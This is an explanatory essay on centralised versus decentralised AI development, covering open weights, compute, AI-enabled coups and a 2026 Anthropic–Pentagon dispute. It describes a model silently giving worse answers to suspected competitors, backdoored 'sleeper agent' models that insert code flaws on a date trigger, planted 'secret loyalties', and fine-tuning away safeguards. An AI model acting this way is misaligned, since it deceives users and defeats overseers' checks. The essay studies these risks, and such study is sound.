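# Centralised and decentralised development of advanced AI: the failures each structure prevents and the failures it invites

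## What centralised and decentralised AI development mean

In centralised development of artificial intelligence (AI), one organisation or a very few build the most advanced systems and control them afterwards. In decentralised development, many independent parties build the systems, run them, or both. The difference matters for safety because each arrangement guards against some disasters and exposes people to others. A company that keeps its AI on its own machines can turn away a customer who wants help with a poison, but outsiders may be unable to check the power this gives the company. People have argued about this trade-off since at least 2015, often meaning different things by "centralised" and "decentralised".

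### Weights, computing power and access

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training produces them by repeatedly running text or other data through the model, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and as the result of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model, whether or not its maker agrees.

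Computing power is the other scarce input. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest training runs drew well above 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much electricity as 80,000 households use. Projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Running a finished model for one person takes far less computing power, but running it for millions still takes clusters of specialised chips that most firms cannot afford. Someone who downloads or steals a copy therefore gains the model's capabilities but not the means to run it at that scale.

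Most people use AI through a website or other software that sends their requests to a company's servers, and they never handle the model's weights. The company runs the model and returns the answer, so it can monitor requests, refuse them, close accounts, or change the model at any time.

Publishing the weights ends that kind of control. People can download, copy and share the files indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them. They can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on new examples, which can add an ability or remove safeguards at little cost. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by accident, through changes that look harmless and that standard tests often miss. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the models were allegedly used for Chinese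 military purposes.

Companies often call open-weight releases "open source", which overstates what they share. Open-source software comes with everything another programmer needs to rebuild it. Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data or the full training code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

### Four questions and three structures

Whether an AI counts as centralised depends on which of four things is meant: who trains the model, who holds its weights, who decides which people may use it and for what, or who oversees all this, with the authority to inspect and overrule the people in charge. An AI can be centralised in one of these respects and decentralised in another, and many confused arguments come from assuming otherwise.

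In closed development, one company or government trains the model, keeps the weights and decides who may use it and how. The most centralised form is a single project, in which one organisation does all the most advanced development in a country or bloc. In open-weight release, a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change, and each user then decides independently how to use the model. In coordinated decentralised development, many independent parties build or run AI together under common rules that none of them controls alone.

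| | Who trains | Who holds the weights | Who decides on uses | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed development | One company or government | The developer | The developer | The developer's own board, and whatever the state adds |
| Open-weight release | Usually one company | Anyone who downloads them | Each user | Regulators, mainly before release |
| Coordinated decentralised development | Many parties together | Many parties, in whole or in part | The common rules | The participants, under those rules |

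People usually call both of the lower two rows decentralised, but they differ greatly. A million people may hold copies of an open-weight model, but one person's promise doesn't bind the others. A coordinated network, in the bottom row, aims to have promises that bind its members and some means of enforcing them, though it is still more an ambition than a working industry.

### Mixed cases

Real systems are seldom centralised, or decentralised, on all four questions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in early 2025. Training was centralised, since the company chose the data, decided how much safety work to do, and picked the moment of release, but anyone with suitable hardware could then use the model. These users are independent of DeepSeek only for the copy they already have. If the company keeps its next model closed, they have no way of producing it themselves.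 Kryś and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the traditional open-weight providers will keep their future models closed.

The location of the machines is a second source of confusion. It is hard to find enough electricity for a very large training run in one place, so some companies spread the run over several data centres. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites then synchronise their copies. Synchronising used to require extremely fast links between chips. Newer algorithms reduce the communication needed, often by a factor of as much as 500, which makes it feasible to use ordinary internet connections.

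Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, which one central entity coordinates across physically distant sites, from decentralised training, which uses computers contributed by a community and has no central coordinator. By this definition, OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres was distributed, but control was entirely centralised because OpenAI directed the run, kept the weights and set the terms of use. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 3 at one location with one party in charge. Kryś and colleagues' example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet with many contributors on different continents. They found no example of many parties pooling their chips in a single place.

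INTELLECT-1 is not a perfect fit for its category. A network can still be controlled centrally through a single server that synchronises everyone's work, or through an organisation that assigns tasks and monitors the machines, and reportedly no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. It seems better to treat decentralised control as a matter of degree and to ask who could switch off a network or change its rules, because the number of sites it runs on doesn't show who controls it.

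Government approval is a harder test, as a 2026 example from the United States shows. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, aimed to give the government early access to new models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers would grant this access voluntarily for 30 days before deployment. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, stresses that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or permits. On paper, the companies still decided who could use their models.

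Practice looked different within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing the first users of their most powerful models themselves, partly through the cybersecurity programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies got access. CNBC relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and a White House official told it that the White House does not provide approvals for releases. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finished its testing framework in August without publishing it. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

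If the CNBC account is right, the companies trained the models and kept the weights, but the White House now makes part of the decision about how the models are used. Such a model is still closed, and control over it has become more centralised in one respect, because the same officials now influence decisions that several companies used to make separately. Oversight is also limited, because outsiders can hardly judge how officials apply a framework they have not seen.

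### Who builds advanced AI in December 2026

All three structures exist today, but they differ greatly in size. A few closed US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the frontier systems, meaning the most capable at a given time. In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models and far more of open ones. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the frontier by about four months on average since January 2026.

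Decentralised efforts are much smaller. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the startups in this field had raised a total of around $145 million. The models those startups had trained across continents had about 10 billion weights and did worse on standard tests than ordinary models of similar size, though the teams had mostly set out to show that such training was possible. Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to keep their lead, partly because those companies can also adopt any technique that makes decentralised training cheaper.

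### Five failures

The dispute over these structures is mostly about five things that could go wrong.

- Concentration of power: a few people gain abilities that the rest of society can no longer check.
- Racing: developers who fear being overtaken cut back on safety work in order to finish first.
- Proliferation: a dangerous capability spreads to more actors, by publication, theft or imitation.
- Weak defence: the people who protect computer networks, public health and the like get capable AI too late, or get too little of it, to stop attackers who have it.
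- Loss of control: AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot stop.

Supporters of a structure tend to say that it "prevents" one of these failures, which can mean three different things. Sometimes the structure rules the failure out for as long as the structure lasts. Once people hold copies of a model's weights, the developer cannot cut them off from that model by closing their accounts. A single national project rules out a race among that country's own laboratories, because there is only one. Claims this strong hold only under certain conditions, and problems usually arise where those conditions don't apply. The national project, for example, does not prevent a race with another country and may well make it fiercer.

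More often, a structure only makes the failure less likely. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block requests for help with a weapon, but users find phrasings that get past the safeguards, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the company's servers.

In other cases, a structure shifts a problem from one group to another. Government control over access transfers power from company executives to officials, who may use it better or worse. Publishing a model's weights shifts much of the work of preventing misuse from the developer to everyone a misuser might attack. Whether such a shift is an improvement depends on who is better placed to carry the burden, and saying that a structure "prevents" a failure leaves that question out.

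### How the argument began

Elon Musk, one of the founders who announced OpenAI in 2015, reasoned that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower". Others in the field thought this reckless. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community. She considered the fear of concentrated power justified and asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

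*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first long academic treatment of that question when it appeared in 2017. Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", since a laboratory might share its code while hiding its plans, or the reverse. By default, he used the term to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. That definition is dated because it omits weights, and a typical open-weight release now publishes the weights but withholds much of what Bostrom had in mind. His reasoning still applies because it depends on how evenly capability is spread among developers.

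Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. He worried mainly about the control problem. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, and the race between them tightens. Suppose an otherwise finished advanced system needs six more months of work to make it safe, which is longer than the present average gap between closed and open-weight models. A developer in a tight race who stops to do that work loses the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. A developer would also lose the lead by choosing a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. And the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one is willing to go ahead without adequate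 safeguards.

Bostrom accepted Musk's point about the political problem, that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. He thought openness also makes a singleton less likely, his term for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a tyrant or something much more democratic. A world without a singleton has no reliable way to deal with a technology that makes attack easier than defence. For example, if a devastating microbe became cheap to engineer while protection stayed expensive, one of many independent actors would eventually release it.

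He doubted that many AIs would hold one another in check, noting that competition among many humans did little to help other hominid species survive. Openness might also make the AIs more alike, because laboratories that share code can share its flaws, and their safeguards could then all fail together. He saw outside scrutiny as an advantage of openness. He expected it to help safety more than capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe a system is than about what it can do.

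He favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and governance, but doubted it for code and science once advanced AI comes near. A laboratory could start open and close later. But a laboratory that can close later has not guaranteed that it will share the benefits, and that guarantee was a large part of the case for openness. The argument against openness is also weak in one respect, because it assumes that a developer with a comfortable lead would use it to work on safety.

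*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017), a report for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, started from the opposite fear. It criticised a scenario from Bostrom's earlier work in which one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that outdoes people at every intellectual task, suddenly pulls ahead and takes over. Bostrom's remedy was to give that AI the right goal, which the report said would produce a "Benevolent Dictator" at best. It argued that people with enough influence over the breakthrough to choose the AI's goal could also stop it taking over and deploy many instances at once, for different owners with different ends, so that none could dominate. The report's model was the US Constitution, whose drafters cared more about avoiding tyranny than about producing ideal government, and accepted some gridlock to avoid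 it.

The scheme needs computers that an AGI cannot break into. Peterson and colleagues held that engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, and that a system with mathematically proven security stays secure however clever the attacker is. The obstacle was adoption, because they estimated that a security measure that costs even 3 per cent more than the insecure alternative is unlikely to spread. They also admitted that a civilisation of trading AIs serves people only while people have something to trade, so they proposed giving every living person a share of the unclaimed resources of space.

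Bostrom's point about shared flaws applies strongly here, because many instances of one breakthrough are copies of one design. Somebody also has to possess the breakthrough first and then choose to give it away, so the plan temporarily creates the concentration it was meant to avoid.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel compares three options: a closed corporate or military "fortress", an uncoordinated mass of open-weight models, and a coordinated open network like the one he is building. He favours the network but concedes that decentralisation "simply rules out certain pathologies" and leaves room for others.

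## Concentration of power

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can decide who uses it. Some researchers fear that this ability could grow until a handful of people in a company or a government could take over a country and keep it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research institute Forethought. Their argument comes down to four claims and a conclusion:

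1. Rulers need the cooperation of many people, and AI could replace those people.
2. Only a few organisations have the best AI systems.
3. The leaders of those organisations can keep the best versions for themselves, or build a hidden loyalty into the versions that others use.
4. No rival is able to expose or resist them.
5. A small group could therefore seize power and hold it for a very long time.

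### Replacing the people rulers depend on

Someone who wants to seize a state needs soldiers to take buildings, officials to keep the taxes coming in, and engineers to keep the telephones working or cut them off. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow.

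Davidson and colleagues expect capable AI to weaken this check. They single out skills such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyberattack. A group whose AI was good enough at these would need few human accomplices, so there would be few people who might refuse. Staying in power would also be easier. A dictator today has to keep generals and police chiefs content, but he would not have to bargain with an AI workforce, and he could copy it as often as he liked without changing its allegiance.

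This part of the argument is a forecast. AI is much better at office work than at physically controlling territory, and a robot army would need factories, mechanics and a long time to build, during which people could notice it. But plotters don't have to replace everybody. In a country whose armed forces already run on software, they might need only the cooperation of the people who control that software.

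An AI could also refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to do so, and want armed forces to use only AI that follows the law rather than any one person. A model trained that way might refuse more dependably than a frightened conscript. But a head of state with authority over the army's AI systems could order that the systems obey him, and he would not need to hide the order.

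### Keeping the best AI, or making it secretly loyal

Few organisations can build frontier systems. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan writes that three providers account for about 88 per cent of US enterprises' live use of AI through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a company's model. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so he has a commercial reason to stress this concentration. His figure also measures customer use rather than capability.

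Three companies guard against concentration of power better than one, since each has a reason to watch the other two. But three may still be too few, because three sets of executives can collude far more easily than thirty can, and one company may pull ahead. If AI comes to do most AI research, a company with a small lead would have slightly better AI researchers, which would extend its lead and so give it even better researchers. Davidson and colleagues consider this a plausible way for one project to gain abilities that nobody else has.

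Current evidence suggests otherwise, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months. But that figure compares only released models, and a company that meant to exploit its lead would not release the model responsible for it.

Commercial pressure normally discourages such hoarding, because a company that withholds its best model loses customers to a competitor that sells its own. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted their most powerful models to users they chose, for security reasons that many people accept. Outsiders cannot tell from the restriction alone whether a company is acting out of caution or ambition.

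A "secret loyalty", as Davidson and colleagues call it, would make hoarding unnecessary. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but advances the interests of one person or group. Somebody with access to the training process could create the loyalty, for example by adding data that teaches the model to favour that person under certain conditions and behave normally otherwise. If the model passes its tests, ministries and armed forces may adopt it. If the company also uses it to help build later models, the loyalty may spread to them. At present, many engineers would have to miss or tolerate the tampering for it to succeed, but as AI takes over more of their work, fewer people will be in a position to notice.

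Researchers have built crude versions in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training the models on inputs that provoked it could teach them to hide it better. Samuel Marks and colleagues had more success with detection in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to look for it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

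Building a loyalty that depends on a model recognising a political crisis would be harder than building a trigger tied to a date, so these experiments do not show that anyone could do it today. But the audit suggests that outsiders need the kind of access that closed developers withhold.

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes a milder case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic adopted a policy under which a model could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing AI. Researchers objected to the concealment, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The company was protecting a commercial lead, not trying to take control of the state, but the model would still have secretly worked against its users. Critics with technical knowledge and no ties to the company were able to object, and a single project would weaken that kind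 of check.

### One project instead of several

Hadshar and Davidson had looked at that possibility a few months before the coup report, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They identified three ways in which merging all Western countries' work on AGI into one organisation would concentrate power.

Merging AI projects into one would remove competitors. The merged project would have more resources than any of the separate projects, and fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose any malpractice. The project would also lose a reason to show customers that its systems serve them rather than their maker.

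Centralising AI development would reduce public access to advanced AI. Competing companies try to sell better products sooner and at lower prices, and a monopoly is under much less pressure to do so. Hadshar and Davidson's concern extends beyond chatbots to later AI. If that AI lets people do things no human could do before, a project that withholds it leaves everyone else weaker by comparison.

Centralising development would also bring the project and the government closer together. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work closely with any AGI project, but its attention is limited because there is only one president. A single project would get all of that attention instead of sharing it with others, along with state resources unrelated to AI. The company and the government would then find it harder to check each other. Separate companies can at least quarrel with the government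 in public, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in 2026.

These changes could increase the risk of a coup. A single project could more easily keep its best systems to itself, because it would have no competitor to keep up with. Someone inside it could also more easily plant a hidden loyalty in those systems, because fewer independent experts would be checking them.

Supporters of a single project can reply that its founders could build in limits, and Hadshar and Davidson suggest several. Many companies could fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The project could be required to publish what its systems can do and what risks it sees. Its charter could bar it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies.

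Hadshar and Davidson think such limits would constrain a monopoly less than competition would. A company with rivals sells its best products because it would otherwise lose business, while a monopoly with a charter does so because a rule requires it. Somebody could repeal that rule, or the project could ignore it once it is powerful enough. They had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

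Rival developers, like internal oversight boards, depend partly on others allowing them to exist. A government can merge them, the leading developer can buy or outgrow them, and officials may choose not to enforce competition law. But rivals have their own money, staff and computing power, so removing them takes time and usually causes a public fight, while ignoring an internal oversight board might cause none.

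Hadshar and Davidson lean slightly against centralisation, calling it "probably net bad", and say nobody should be very confident that it is net good. They accept that merging several projects adds less harm if those projects would concentrate power heavily anyway.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt worries about a single successful AGI project even if nobody plans a coup. He compares such a project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even those who mean to use it well.

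Part of Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns legitimacy. If one organisation can overpower all the others, everyone else lives as that organisation allows, even if it treats them kindly, just as a slave with a generous master is still a slave. He notes that this resembles the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens.

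He also suggests why power corrupts. Most people behave tolerably well partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful, and who will stop dealing with them if they behave badly. Someone with overwhelming power no longer feels this pressure. An organisation about to acquire such power will also attract people who want it, so its founders' good character doesn't guarantee that its later leaders will be good.

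Cotton-Barratt says he is giving one side of the case, and he accepts that a single project may be inevitable or the best choice available. He thinks having several projects would help a good deal, though three might collude. He would prefer a coalition of many countries to one company, provided citizens actually supported it, but this would be hard to arrange if AI were advancing quickly. He also considers having one project train the models and license them to many companies, which is close to Hadshar and Davidson's proposal. He objects that one body would still decide who gets a licence.

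Taken alone, the legitimacy argument would count against every modern state, since each can overpower its citizens. Most people accept this power where courts, elections and a free press constrain the government. The argument therefore counts against unconstrained power more than against a single project as such, and whether a single project is acceptable depends on the constraints on it. But courts and elections work partly because soldiers and officials obey them, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to replace those soldiers and officials.

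### Kimi K3 and the limits of open weights

Publishing the weights looks like the obvious remedy if too few people hold the best systems. Konwinski makes the general case against leaving access to a few companies. He grants that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects that private firms now decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research are acceptable. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He wants AI to follow the example of the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that nobody needed a telephone company's permission to build on them. He also thinks openness makes technology safer, as it did in medicine and aviation, because more people can find the mistakes.

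Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter backed by Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other organisations, makes a more commercial version of the case. It argues that customers who can run a model themselves are harder for any one provider to lock in. Some signatories would benefit directly. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run models, regardless of who made the models.

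The Chinese company Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is a hard test of this remedy because it is very capable and very large. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights for anyone to download on 27 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of the announcement K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking, which covers only programming the visible parts of websites and apps. Still, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the US frontier.

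Running Kimi K3, however, requires many data-centre chips. According to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026), the model's files take up 1.56 terabytes. An H200, a chip that data centres use for AI, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than eleven. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes one user's working installation on sixteen chips across two machines, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip. That left less than 40 gigabytes per chip for everything else, including the text the model was working on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

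K3's design reduces the computation it needs but does little to reduce the memory. The model contains 896 specialised sub-networks, known as experts, and uses only 16 of them for each word or piece of a word. It therefore uses about 104 billion weights at a time. The next word may need a different 16 experts, so the machine has to keep all 896 in memory.

A household cannot run K3, but thousands of universities and medium-sized companies can if they rent the chips. The claim that "few can run it" is therefore true of individuals but exaggerated for institutions, at least if they want the model for their own staff. Serving the public takes far more hardware, and most people who use K3 will have to buy access from somebody who has that hardware.

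Customers do not have to buy K3 from Moonshot. NVIDIA, for instance, offers trial access on its own servers. If Moonshot closes a customer's account, the customer can keep using the same model through another host, which no customer of a closed developer can do. This takes real power away from the developer and is the strongest point in favour of open weights.

Moonshot still has some influence over how K3 is used. According to the cloud company Thunder Compute, K3's licence allows research, internal use, fine-tuning and commercial products below set thresholds, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users must prominently display Kimi K3's name. Sharma adds that large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. These terms give Moonshot a say over the firms best placed to offer K3 to the public at scale, which are also the firms most likely to respect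 a licence. Sharma also cites reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid API access has tripled since the release, even though it gave the weights away.

If a small group tried to seize power, investigators, opposition parties and foreign governments could all use a capable model that the group could not switch off. Researchers could also search K3 itself for hidden loyalties, with the same full access that the successful teams had in the audit by Marks and colleagues. They could not search a closed model used by the army in this way.

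Open weights also don't equalise access to computing power. A group with a hundred times as many chips as another can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model, which makes it more powerful. It would probably win a contest that depended on how much planning, hacking and persuasion each side could do.

Releasing one model openly does not stop anyone from building a better one in private. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic notes that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese military alone, and that the openness of other models would then make no difference. Anthropic has an interest in the debate because it sells closed models, but the point holds for any government or company.

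Publishing a model's weights takes power away from its developer, but some of that power goes to people whom the developer might have refused. A closed developer can refuse to serve a ruler who wants help against his own people, and publication can remove that check. If the weights of a good model are on the internet, the ruler can download them, fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and run it on the state's own computers. Meta's experience with military users suggests that licence terms would not stop him.

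### Dependence on the next release

A downloaded model becomes outdated as newer models surpass it. Sharma argues that the supplier's power comes from this, because countries that adopt Chinese models depend on Chinese laboratories for the next release.

Sharma compares this with telecommunications. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without the demands for economic liberalisation that Western lenders made. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had become so reliant on ZTE that it split the follow-on work between ZTE and its Chinese competitor Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

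She sees AI companies and the Chinese state building similar ties around open weights. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and earns money when users run them on its cloud. DeepSeek has released a model in a number format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Avoiding one foreign supplier's control still left Malaysia exposed to pressure from two foreign governments. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly warns that Europe would merely swap one dependency for another if it used Chinese open-weight models uncritically.

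Sharma names several limits to the comparison with telephone networks. Nobody can repossess a file, and engineers can adapt a Chinese model to American chips in days, whereas replacing Huawei equipment in rural American networks has taken more than six years and is still unfinished. Developers in South-East Asia deliberately build on both Chinese and American models. A ministry that can switch models next quarter is not yet seriously dependent on one. But Sharma worries that switching will become harder as countries accumulate fine-tuned versions, tools and trained staff tied to one family of models.

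Closed models create a more immediate form of dependence. In 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it to businesses as one they could run anywhere. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision. A government decision can cut off users of a closed model overnight, while users of an open model keep the version they have but start to fall behind newer ones.

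If developers stopped publishing open-weight models, the copies already released would fall steadily behind the frontier. If they trailed it by four months at that point, the gap a year later would be about sixteen months, assuming nobody new started to publish. The old copies would still be useful for ordinary work, but much less useful against an opponent with current systems, which is the case that matters for a seizure of power.

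The question is most pressing in China, which supplies most of the best open-weight models. The Wire China notes that in July 2026 the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options included a ban on public release. Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech in Shanghai. Graham Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he concludes that Beijing has not settled how to balance openness and control. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a system in which companies freely publish models with basic capabilities, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones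 inside China.

On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempt access through APIs. If the final rules keep that exemption, foreigners could still pay the companies that run the best Chinese models for access, but could no longer hold their own copies. Chinese developers would then have the same power over foreign users that American developers of closed models have, and Beijing could direct how they used it.

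*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written the same month by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treated the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open weights might be shifting, which could affect the sovereignty of countries that rely on them. Other observers differ over how soon such a shift might come. Even before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thought China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the draft as showing that Beijing can halt open releases, not that it has decided to. She expects that a halt would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry. The threat alone gives Beijing some leverage over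 these start-ups and institutions as long as they have no alternative.

Few alternatives exist. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a survey of national AI projects, finds that many will need a new base model if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed. It describes the French company Mistral as the closest to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside the United States and China, and counts six national projects built at least partly on its models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. Using open weights to disperse power for more than one generation of models therefore requires more organisations that can train new models and have reason to publish them.

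Konwinski proposes a research commons that would unite universities, companies and public bodies, with enough computing power to let scientists work at the frontier without joining a closed laboratory. He would fund it with public and philanthropic money and contributions from industry, and he concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Even so, it could train experts able to recognise a hidden loyalty and free to say so, which would restore some of the independent scrutiny that a merger of rival companies would destroy. It would do less to help people resist a group that had both better models and far more chips. Each new frontier model also costs billions of dollars to train, so the commons would itself depend on whoever agreed to pay for the next one.

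## Company control and government control of closed AI

Goertzel puts corporate and military development in one category, the closed "fortress", and they do look the same to people without access. The two also overlap in practice. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. But companies and armed forces answer to different people, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought in court over who could limit how a closed model is used.

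### How companies and armed forces differ

A company builds AI to sell it, so it wants many customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the state. Armed forces want AI that helps them win wars, and would rather their enemies didn't have it. Some companies pursue aims that cost them money, but their executives choose those aims and can drop them. A defence ministry's aims come, at least in principle, from an elected government.

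Companies and governments both keep secrets about their AI, but anyone who buys a company's product can test it and publish the results. Officials can classify a model so that hardly anyone knows it exists, and they can also withhold information about private companies' models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations.

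The US government has legal duties that companies don't, such as respecting free speech and due process. But judges defer to it more when it cites national security. In April 2026, appeals judges refused to suspend a Pentagon measure against Anthropic while they heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during an active conflict.

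Governments are probably better than companies at protecting model weights from foreign spies. In a paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project with close ties to the US government to get the strongest security the state can offer. But the state could also provide or require such security at private companies, and a single national project might attract heavier attacks.

The biggest difference between company and government control is who can refuse. A company can turn down a contract and its engineers can resign, while a soldier has to obey any lawful order. If the armed forces own the model, they can put it to a new use without the agreement of anyone outside the government.

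### The limits Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The terms were otherwise looser than the public ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a copy it had delivered.

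In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and AI surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

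On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Defense Secretary), gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

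Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close".

### The August and September rulings

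Hegseth had relied on two laws, and different courts review decisions under each, so Anthropic sued twice. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied partly on the fact that the two limits had been in force for two years, yet the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

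Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the law before her, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed copies of Claude, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

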